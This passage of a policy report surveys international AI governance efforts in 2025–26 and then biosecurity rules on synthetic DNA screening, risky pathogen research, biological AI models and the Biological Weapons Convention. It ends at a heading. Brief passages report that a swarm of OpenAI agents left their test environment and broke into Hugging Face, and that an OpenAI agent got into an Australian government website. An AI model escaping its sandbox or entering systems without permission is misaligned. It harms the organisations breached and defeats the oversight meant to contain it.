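The word "safety" has been disappearing from the names of these bodies too. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its joint testing continued, and the new name arguably describes that work better. The change also made the work easier to support for an American administration that dislikes talk of AI safety.

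### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss policy, with sessions in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI.

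The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, but members wanted different things from it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said that they still wanted help building AI capacity, even though they had been flexible in the negotiations.

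The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not block the appointments because the Assembly decides by majority. It can do so partly because its resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

The Panel has already taken up frontier risks. In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident that July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The Panel can explain such an incident to every government at once, but it cannot require a company to hand over its records.

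China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, according to Gokce (2026) in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the signatories. The United States is not a member.

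WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, and quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. These aims would fit either an organisation that trains officials and shares technology or one that writes safety rules. WAICO is four months old and has not yet set a test for models or required incident reporting.

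The table rates the six efforts on the scales from the first section. The ratings are judgements, and WAICO's are provisional.

| Effort | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Low | Low | Low | Up to nearly 90 endorsements, including the US and China |
| G7 code and OECD reporting | Low: voluntary | Medium | Low: the OECD collects and publishes answers | Companies that choose to report |
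| Council of Europe convention | High for parties once in force, with wide exemptions | Low to medium | Low: a conference of the parties | Mainly Europe and its partners; not China |
| Institutes' network | Low | Medium to high in joint tests | Low | Ten members, including the US; not China |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Low | Low | Low: advice and discussion | All 193 UN members |
| WAICO | Low: a treaty with general aims | Low | Low so far | 29 founding members, including China and Russia; not the US |

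None of the six is high on delegation, so none is high on all four scales. The convention has the strongest legal form, the institutes have the most exact methods, and the UN has the widest membership. A treaty that combined these strengths would be a global standard. In September 2026, a group of governments and Singapore separately suggested steps towards one.

### The proposals of September 2026

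Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched the first proposal on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Türkiye.

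The signatories call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that could write standards, make verification possible and call governments together when models pass certain capability levels.

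The call is more cautious than some coverage suggested. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the leaders as urging binding measures, but the text names no law or authority that would make the testing mandatory. Governments are to "explore" an institution but have not agreed to found one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. IAEA inspectors rely on detailed agreements with each country, and the call has no equivalent.

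The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories. The absence of the United States and China matters most, since their companies train nearly all the leading models. Britain's and France's absence is harder to explain, because both had hosted summits and spoke in favor of stronger safeguards at the UN that same week.

Singapore made the second proposal on 26 September. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states must "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", The Straits Times reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. The specific requirements would come later, as with the 1992 climate convention. Balakrishnan added that countries might need an institution for common technical standards, and cited the International Telecommunication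 Union and the IAEA as examples. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake.

He also said governments could start work before any treaty by agreeing on what AI can do, making their tests comparable and reporting serious incidents quickly across borders, with the UN Panel and the Dialogue as a base, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. Singapore already belongs to the institutes' network, where much of the work on comparable tests takes place.

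### The American reply and the Chinese position

The Security Council, the UN body responsible for peace and security, met on 23 September at France's request. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios told the meeting the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". "Superintelligence" is President Trump's preferred word for AI in general. Kratsios also said that dialogue on AI, in the Council or anywhere else, could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance".

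Kratsios gave two reasons. One was that Americans' elected representatives would make rules for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people. This is a reasonable objection to a world regulator, but it doesn't deal with the harm that one country's model can do to people in another, who have no vote in the first country's elections. On the day of the meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

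His other reason was that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", so international bodies should share good practice and help countries build their own expertise. This is an argument against fixing detailed limits too early, but a much weaker one against shared testing and incident reports, because these help people understand the technology.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" and closer alignment of technical standards, according to The Irish Times. He wanted the UN to have an important role and said every country should be free to choose its AI products. He also criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology, an apparent reference to American efforts to build supply chains that depend less on China. His position is friendlier to global rules than Kratsios's, but it commits China to little. Fu did not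 say what developers would have to do or who would check, and a consensus-based framework would let any state, including China, refuse limits it disliked.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the Security Council meeting, includes his remarks and those of the French foreign minister, who wanted states to write common rules within the UN. Russia therefore agrees with the United States that safeguards are a national matter, but is far more willing to discuss them at the UN.

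Two days after the Council met, the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Trump told reporters that he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot".

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, within a year (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He is stepping down after a decade in office, so his successor will have to pursue it.

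Over the next two days, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific Panel and the Dialogue. There were 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), but 42 according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text, and China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

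The EU had welcomed both bodies a year earlier, so its objection probably does not mean it now opposes them. Who the sponsor was may have mattered as much as the wording. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China.

### Whether overlapping bodies help or hinder

With so many bodies to choose from, a government can join the one that requires the least of it and present that as its contribution. Scholars of international organisations call this forum shopping, and there is some evidence that governments do it with AI. The United States works with allies in the G7 and the institutes' network, neither of which includes China, while China has founded an organisation that does not include the United States. Each country can shape the rules of its own group without persuading the other.

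Fu warned the Council that exclusive groups could lead to fragmented technical standards and incompatible systems, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China had itself added a new body two months before. Overlap also strains small foreign ministries, which may have only one or two people who understand AI, too few to prepare for every meeting in Geneva, New York, Paris and Shanghai.

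Forum shopping explains the lack of a global standard only if governments would accept stricter rules when they had no other forum. The United States seems unwilling to do so. Kratsios rejected global governance in every forum, so closing the G7 process would not bring the United States into a UN treaty. The argument works better for countries that join some initiatives but not others. Britain refused the Paris statement, endorsed the one from New Delhi and did not join the Norwegian–Finnish call at launch. It would have more to lose by staying out if there were only one negotiation.

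The case for overlap is that nobody yet knows which rules work, and small groups can try things that a body of 193 states would take years to approve. The best example is the voluntary pledge companies made in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. By 2026 California required large developers to publish and follow one, and the European Code included a similar commitment for its signatories. If every government had waited for a universal text, the idea might still be in draft.

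Overlap between forums can also keep some cooperation going when one of them fails. After the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, their institutes kept testing models together. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO and its president signed the Norwegian–Finnish call, so at least one government has ties to both camps.

Experiments with AI rules are useful only if others can compare the results and copy what works, but no international body is responsible for making that comparison. AI safety institutes compare tests but not laws, and the OECD publishes what companies report about their AI practices without evaluating it. Without a common measure, a company can point to whichever test it passes most easily.

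The separate efforts could probably agree most easily on incident reporting. The Norwegian–Finnish call and Singapore's speech both include requests for it. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked for it at the Security Council, and Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident too. Sharing reports would not require any government to accept a foreign decision about a model's release, so it would avoid much of what Kratsios objected to. But companies and governments would still have to reveal failures they might prefer to keep private.

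## Biosecurity rules for synthetic DNA, dangerous research and biological AI models

Governments, suppliers and AI companies largely agree on how suppliers should screen orders for synthetic DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking the US government, in an open letter, to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But most screening rules are voluntary, still under debate or not yet fully in force.

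### How a supplier screens an order

DNA suppliers that screen orders do it in much the same way. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence and customer checks, and industry and government guidance covers the rest of the process.

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of pathogens, toxins and sequences of concern. It compares both the DNA itself and the proteins that the DNA would encode. If there is a worrying match, a human expert looks at it, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.
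2. The supplier checks the customer. For an ordinary order, this means confirming the customer's name, institution and address. For a sequence of concern, the supplier also asks what the customer plans to do with it and whether the institution does that kind of work.
3. The supplier fills the order, asks for more information or refuses. If it cannot resolve its doubts, it contacts the authorities, which in the United States usually means the FBI.
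4. The supplier keeps a record of the order, the result and the decision. American and British texts ask for between three and eight years.

Expert review is the expensive part of screening. Its share of the cost of an order has grown as the price of DNA has fallen, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009 two of the largest DNA suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automated check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the proposal within months, after others in the field criticized it.

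### The industry protocol and the ISO standard

Later that year the same two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to follow a common screening protocol. They check every order against a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one public database, and keep the results for at least eight years. They supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to laboratories that can show they do legitimate research. A reseller that wants such DNA must first identify the final user.

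Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls this "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Suppliers outside the consortium have promised nothing. They can win customers by skipping a step that costs money and delays orders, so Gammack wants the government to regulate his industry.

Companies outside the consortium can adopt ISO 20688-2, the 2024 technical standard. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening orders for synthetic DNA. It covers genes, longer fragments and whole genomes, while a companion standard covers the production and quality of shorter pieces. But a supplier could meet every requirement in ISO 20688-2 without checking orders against a list of pathogens, because the standard only recommends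 that step. To use it as law, a government would have to make the standard's main biosecurity recommendations mandatory.

### The United States

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first screening guidance in 2010, asking suppliers to detect dangerous stretches of DNA as short as 200 base pairs. The guidance was voluntary and applied only to double-stranded DNA. Officials had preferred guidance to a law partly because it was easier to update and did not require setting up a regulator. New guidance in 2023 reduced the length to 50 and added RNA and single-stranded DNA. It also covered makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

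The next step was to tie screening to research funding. In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a framework that told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers declared their own compliance, and no agency had a finished method for checking it. The requirement took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, explains that the order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. The order gave them 90 days, but they took 18 months.

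During that time it was unclear what suppliers had to do. Epstein and colleagues write that the order revoked the earlier requirements, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) treats the framework as still in force in early October 2026. A stricter version, due to start on 13 October, would require suppliers to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble something on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

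#### The policy of November 2026

The White House released the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) to a verified screener, confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep its records for at least eight years.

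The biggest change from 2024 is that suppliers no longer certify their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will write the screening standards, test screeners against them, and maintain the list of sequences of concern. HHS will publish the names of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. A foreign government could in principle accept a NIST-verified screener for its own market, whereas a supplier's own declaration would give it little evidence of adequate screening.

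NSTM-6 is also stricter on benchtop machines. The 2024 framework covered who could buy one. Under the new policy, the machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government. The requirements start in phases and take full effect in October 2027.

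The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. How much this matters depends on how suppliers respond. A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of US customers for double-stranded DNA. Most large suppliers will therefore want certification, and some may find it simpler to screen everyone. But NTI points out that nothing requires a certified supplier to screen its private customers, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to take part. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST needs funding to do its work under it.

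#### The bills in Congress

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would make gene synthesis screening a legal requirement. The Senate bill, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen, and would set up audits and adversarial tests, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The House bill dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

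NTI wants Congress to merge the two into a single law that covers sales to both American and foreign customers, with binding rules from the Department of Commerce within a year. Major US suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds rare agreement between both parties and industry, but warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Large suppliers that already screen would gain from a law that imposed the same costs on smaller competitors. Their support is still useful evidence that the rules are workable, since these suppliers would have to follow them.

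### The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand

The British government published its screening guidance in October 2024. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months. Customers should say when an order contains a sequence of concern, and both sides should keep records of such orders for at least three years. The guidance also covers resellers and makers of benchtop machines, but compliance is voluntary. Older laws do bind buyers in some cases. Sites that hold certain listed pathogens and toxins, or some of their genetic material, must notify the government. Under the guidance, suppliers should ask for proof of any authorisation the buyer needs.

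The European Commission proposed the EU Biotech Act in December 2025. The screening duties are in a proposed regulation, which would apply directly in all member states. A directive proposed at the same time, which each country would have to write into national law, deals with other matters.

The regulation would classify sequences of concern and benchtop synthesisers as "biotechnology products of concern". Suppliers would have to screen orders, check that customers are legitimate and report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. These duties would apply regardless of who funds the buyer, so the EU's rule would be broader than NSTM-6. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before the regulation becomes law. For now, the EU relies on export controls and laboratory safety rules, neither of which requires every supplier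 to screen.

New Zealand is also pursuing legislation. Its Gene Technology Bill would let the government approve and oversee suppliers, make rules on sequence checks, customer checks and benchtop machines, and prosecute those who do not comply. Screening is a small part of the bill, which would reform the country's rules on genetic modification. Whether it passes may therefore depend on arguments about modified crops and animals that have little to do with biosecurity.

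### China and countries without a screening rule

China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register any equipment and biological materials that are on a control list, and bars individuals from buying them. China also restricts exports of listed pathogens and some of their genetic material. These laws cover particular items but do not set out a public procedure for screening every DNA order. Kato and colleagues find that published screening requirements vary across Asia, and caution against assuming that China, Japan, India and Singapore follow a single model.

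Many other countries have no screening rule. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that provides free screening software, has mapped more than 700 suppliers worldwide, but an outsider can identify screening at only 69 of them. IBBIS interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used.

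The figure of 69 probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Some suppliers may screen without advertising it, and each company counts equally on the map, regardless of how much DNA it sells. The IGSC has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, although that estimate is old. Both figures can be right if a few large companies do most of the business.

Zakaria and colleagues attribute the lack of rules mostly to missing policy, cost and unclear regulation rather than to opposition. A government with no synthesis industry may never have considered the question. A small supplier that wants to screen orders faces overlapping guidance and may have nobody on staff who can interpret it. Free software reduces the cost of checking sequences, but someone still has to investigate the matches.

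### One order from five buyers

Suppose a laboratory orders a 1,500-nucleotide gene for vaccine research. The gene helps a regulated animal virus cause disease, but it cannot produce a virus by itself. Five buyers could each place the same order with a supplier in their own country.

In late 2026, a US university laboratory with a federal grant is in a transition period, because NSTM-6 has replaced the 2024 framework but is still being phased in. By October 2027, the laboratory will have to use a certified supplier. A verified screener will flag the gene, the supplier will check the laboratory's identity and purpose, and the FBI or another federal authority will receive a report even if the work is legitimate. If the laboratory buys from an uncertified supplier, its whole university could lose funding.

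A private US firm can buy a gene from a supplier that does not screen orders. American law does control some genetic material directly. For example, anyone who wants the complete genome of certain regulated viruses needs government authorisation, whoever is paying. A single gene that cannot produce the virus usually falls outside that control.

The guidance describes nearly the same check as the American policy, but a UK university's supplier may lawfully skip it. The university must still assess the risks of working with harmful material and obtain any authorisation that the particular organism requires.

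An EU company has to follow laboratory safety law, and its supplier would need an export licence to send controlled genetic material outside the EU. However, no EU-wide rule requires the supplier to screen the company's orders. Under the proposed regulation, the company would face the same check as a public laboratory.

In a country with no rules on synthetic DNA, a buyer can order from a local supplier without any compulsory check. If the buyer orders from abroad, the exporting country's law applies, so an American supplier, for instance, may need an export licence for the gene.

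| Buyer | Compulsory in late 2026 | Compulsory later |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded US laboratory | Controls on listed genetic material; NSTM-6 is phasing in | Certified supplier, screening, customer check, report and eight-year record, by October 2027 |
| Private US firm | Controls on listed genetic material | Screening by every supplier, if Congress passes a law like S. 3741 |
| UK university | Risk assessment, and authorisation for listed organisms | No screening duty under the current guidance |
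| EU company | Laboratory safety and export rules | Screening, customer check and reports, if the EU Biotech Act passes |
| Buyer in a country with no rule | Nothing at home; the exporter's law if the DNA comes from abroad | Depends on future national law and the exporter's country |

An IGSC member would probably handle all five orders much the same way. But the texts differ on what counts as a sequence of concern. The British definition leaves out a gene if an unregulated relative of the virus also carries it. The American guidance of 2023 covers harmful sequences from regulated and unregulated organisms alike. Such differences would complicate mutual recognition, because a supplier could pass one country's test and still miss orders that another country wants it to catch. NIST and its foreign counterparts could narrow this gap by working on a shared list.

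Cost explains the lack of a common rule among these wealthy democracies better than differing priorities do. Their governments describe the same danger and nearly the same check, but a supplier that screens can lose business to one that does not. In the United States, a change of government also interrupted a policy that both administrations supported in principle. Rivalry between the United States and China does not explain much. ChinaTalk argues that neither government has a very strong reason to oppose screening, which places little burden on AI developers and is relatively easy to verify. But China has not faced a concrete proposal for a shared screening rule, so it is too early to rule out rivalry as an obstacle.

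### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Screening covers what a laboratory buys but not the experiments it does afterwards. The most controversial experiments are those that could make a virus more contagious or more deadly in people. They are a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most gain-of-function research is harmless, such as making a bacterium produce insulin.

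The United States has controlled this research mainly through funding. In 2014 it paused federal money for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review. A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to start on 6 May 2025, but Executive Order 14292, signed the day before, directed agencies to replace it. The order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and in countries without adequate oversight.

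The replacement arrived in July 2026. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that it rests on three principles, reproduced in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The first is that some research is too risky to pursue at all. The second is that the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks. The third is that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work. The second principle seems to extend beyond federally funded research, but the government enforces its rules mainly through research money, so a company that takes none has less to lose.

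Other countries rely more on general laws. In Canada, a laboratory needs a licence to work with most human pathogens, whether it is publicly or privately funded. China's Biosecurity Law sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval or registration for medium- and high-risk projects. In the EU, a laboratory must assess the risks before it genetically modifies a micro-organism, and the most dangerous work needs official consent. The UK has similar rules. These European laws are mainly about biosafety, so a project with good containment could comply even if its published results would help someone build a weapon.

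If a company wanted to make a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals, Canadian officials would examine the project because of the organism, and Chinese officials would examine it because of its risk category. In the United States, the company would avoid the review that comes with a federal grant, but it would still need approval for some work on viruses that American law specifically lists.

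A global standard for research would be harder to write than one for screening DNA orders. Suppliers using the same software and database should get the same match for the same gene, but expert committees can agree on every fact about a bird flu experiment and still disagree about whether its benefits justify the risk. Governments could more easily agree on which experiments need review than on what reviewers should decide.

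### AI models trained on biological data

The AI laws covered earlier apply mostly to general-purpose models, which can explain laboratory methods in ordinary language. Biological AI models are trained on DNA, RNA or protein data. Zakaria and colleagues distinguish these models by what they can do. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which mainly helps people understand existing biology. Other models generate designs for new proteins. The Evo models, trained on genomes, can generate designs for whole genetic systems, and researchers have used them to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

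Biological AI models can fall below the computing thresholds in AI laws. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, used roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train Evo 2, which it released in 2025. That is about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of the threshold in California, New York and South Korea.

Lower thresholds alone would not bring such a model under these laws. California's law covers models that have general outputs and that people can adapt to many tasks. The European Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a test. A model that produces only DNA sequences would probably fail both tests, whatever its size. The EU AI Act also exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research.

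The United States briefly had a separate reporting threshold for biological AI models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^23 operations if its training data was mainly biological sequences. This was a thousandth of the order's general threshold, and Evo 2 would have far exceeded it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the California, New York and EU laws have no equivalent.

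There are good reasons not to simply restore the lower threshold. It would cover academic groups that design enzymes and medicines, and many of these groups have no compliance staff. Computing power is also a poor guide to how dangerous a biological model is, because much depends on its training data. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, but a compute threshold would not require or reward that precaution. Regulators could ask developers about their data and test what their models can do, but they would first need tests that distinguish dangerous abilities from those used in ordinary biology.

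Another option is to control access. Zakaria and colleagues note recent calls for developers to check who their users are before giving them the most capable biological tools, much as DNA suppliers check customers. This would work better for models that people use through a company's website than for those they can download and run themselves.

DNA suppliers can check a biological AI model's designs even where no law covers the model. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screeners on AI-designed sequences, which would let regulators improve these checks without first agreeing on which biological models to regulate.

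## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspectors

Nearly every government has promised under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention never to make or keep biological weapons, but no international body has ever had the job of checking whether they comply. Members came closest to creating one in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft agreement that had taken more than six years to negotiate. They are now trying to agree on how to restart talks about checking compliance, and their current negotiations have one week left, from 7 to 11 December 2026.

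### What the 1972 text bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. States could still make and store them, and many joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little to gain from a weapon that poorer states might copy. Britain had already proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971. The BWC opened for signature the next year and took effect in 1975.

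The BWC bans equipment designed to deliver dangerous organisms and toxins as weapons, and it allows members to keep the organisms and toxins themselves only for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", such as vaccine research. Specialists call this test of purpose the general purpose criterion. It covers materials and technologies as well as finished weapons, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains. A list of forbidden organisms would be easier to check, but a cheat could use one that was not listed.

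The drawback is that an observer has to judge intent. Suppose an inspector finds that a military laboratory has grown ten litres of anthrax bacteria and is exposing monkeys to them in a sealed chamber. The director says his staff are testing a vaccine, and armies do test vaccines this way. But the same experiment would show how large a dose a weapon has to deliver. The inspector could not determine the purpose from the chamber alone, and would want to know how much bacteria the vaccine tests require, whether anyone has studied how to dry the bacteria into a fine powder, and who ordered the work.

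Counting biological material does not help much either. A nuclear inspector can compare the amount of uranium entering a plant with the amount leaving. CBW Events (2025) points out that biological materials are hard to track this way because living organisms reproduce and die. A laboratory can grow a large stock from one small vial and destroy it before an inspector arrives.

A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, and one of them was already breaking the treaty.

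### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a leak but could not prove it, and some independent scientists found the meat story plausible. The dispute lasted until the 1990s, when Russia let a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interview the victims' families. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

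The larger programme came to light because people disclosed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where they saw unusually large production equipment and a chamber that looked suitable for explosive tests. Their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. The visitors left more suspicious than before, but confirmation came from the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who acknowledged the programme in 1992.

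Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to open sites to one another. Russian officials visited American sites, including some owned by Pfizer, and the American drug industry became warier of foreign inspectors. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s, largely over access to Russia's military laboratories, which remain closed to outsiders.

This history supports both sides of the later argument about inspections. A government can run an enormous programme while belonging to the treaty, so a promise alone is weak protection. But experts who walked through the buildings could not prove a violation when their hosts denied it, even though a defector had told them what to look for.

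### The annual declarations

The members' only formal tool for openness is the annual declarations they agreed on in 1986. Participation was poor for decades but has improved recently. Governments filed 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024. By 9 December 2025 they had filed 117 for that year, the sixth record in a row, according to CBW Events. About 38% of the then 189 members had still filed nothing.

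A missing declaration is poor evidence of a secret programme. Bhutan's delegation told the August 2025 session that the main obstacle to submitting declarations was a lack of resources, not a lack of political will, and others agreed. A government has to collect information from health, farming, defence and research bodies that may rarely talk to each other. Japan has promoted a gradual approach, in which a government starts with the forms it can complete and adds the rest later. Simpler forms would probably bring in more declarations, but each would contain less information.

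A completed declaration does not prove compliance either. The Soviet Union filed declarations in the late 1980s while Biopreparat was still developing biological weapons. Nobody has the authority to visit a site and compare it with the form, and governments keep many of the forms from the public. Members accept that they did not design the system to judge compliance. They also disagree on whether filing is voluntary, since some regard the 1986 decision as a political commitment to file. In 2025 several delegations supported making filing compulsory.

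### The draft protocol of 2001

In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether science offered a way to check compliance. The experts identified 21 possible measures, some used on site and others from a distance. In September 1993 they reported that some of these measures could strengthen the treaty, but they did not claim that any single one would be enough. CBW Events calls their report the last thorough study of the science of verifying the BWC, so the technical groundwork predates most of modern genetics.

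The members then created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. It met from 1995 to 2001 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, who produced a compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001. The text would have set up an international organisation to run three kinds of check.

- **Declarations** would have been compulsory for the most relevant sites, such as biodefence programmes, the highest-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants.
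- **Visits** would have gone to declared sites chosen at random, and to sites whose declarations raised questions. The host would have had a large say in what the visitors saw.
- **Investigations** would have followed an accusation that a state had used biological weapons or was making them at a particular site.

For a vaccine company, the protocol would mostly have meant paperwork. Its government would have declared the plant, and a small team might later have made a short visit to check that the declaration was accurate. A plant under suspicion would have faced a more intrusive investigation, but only if the organisation's executive council approved it.

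### The American objections and the replies

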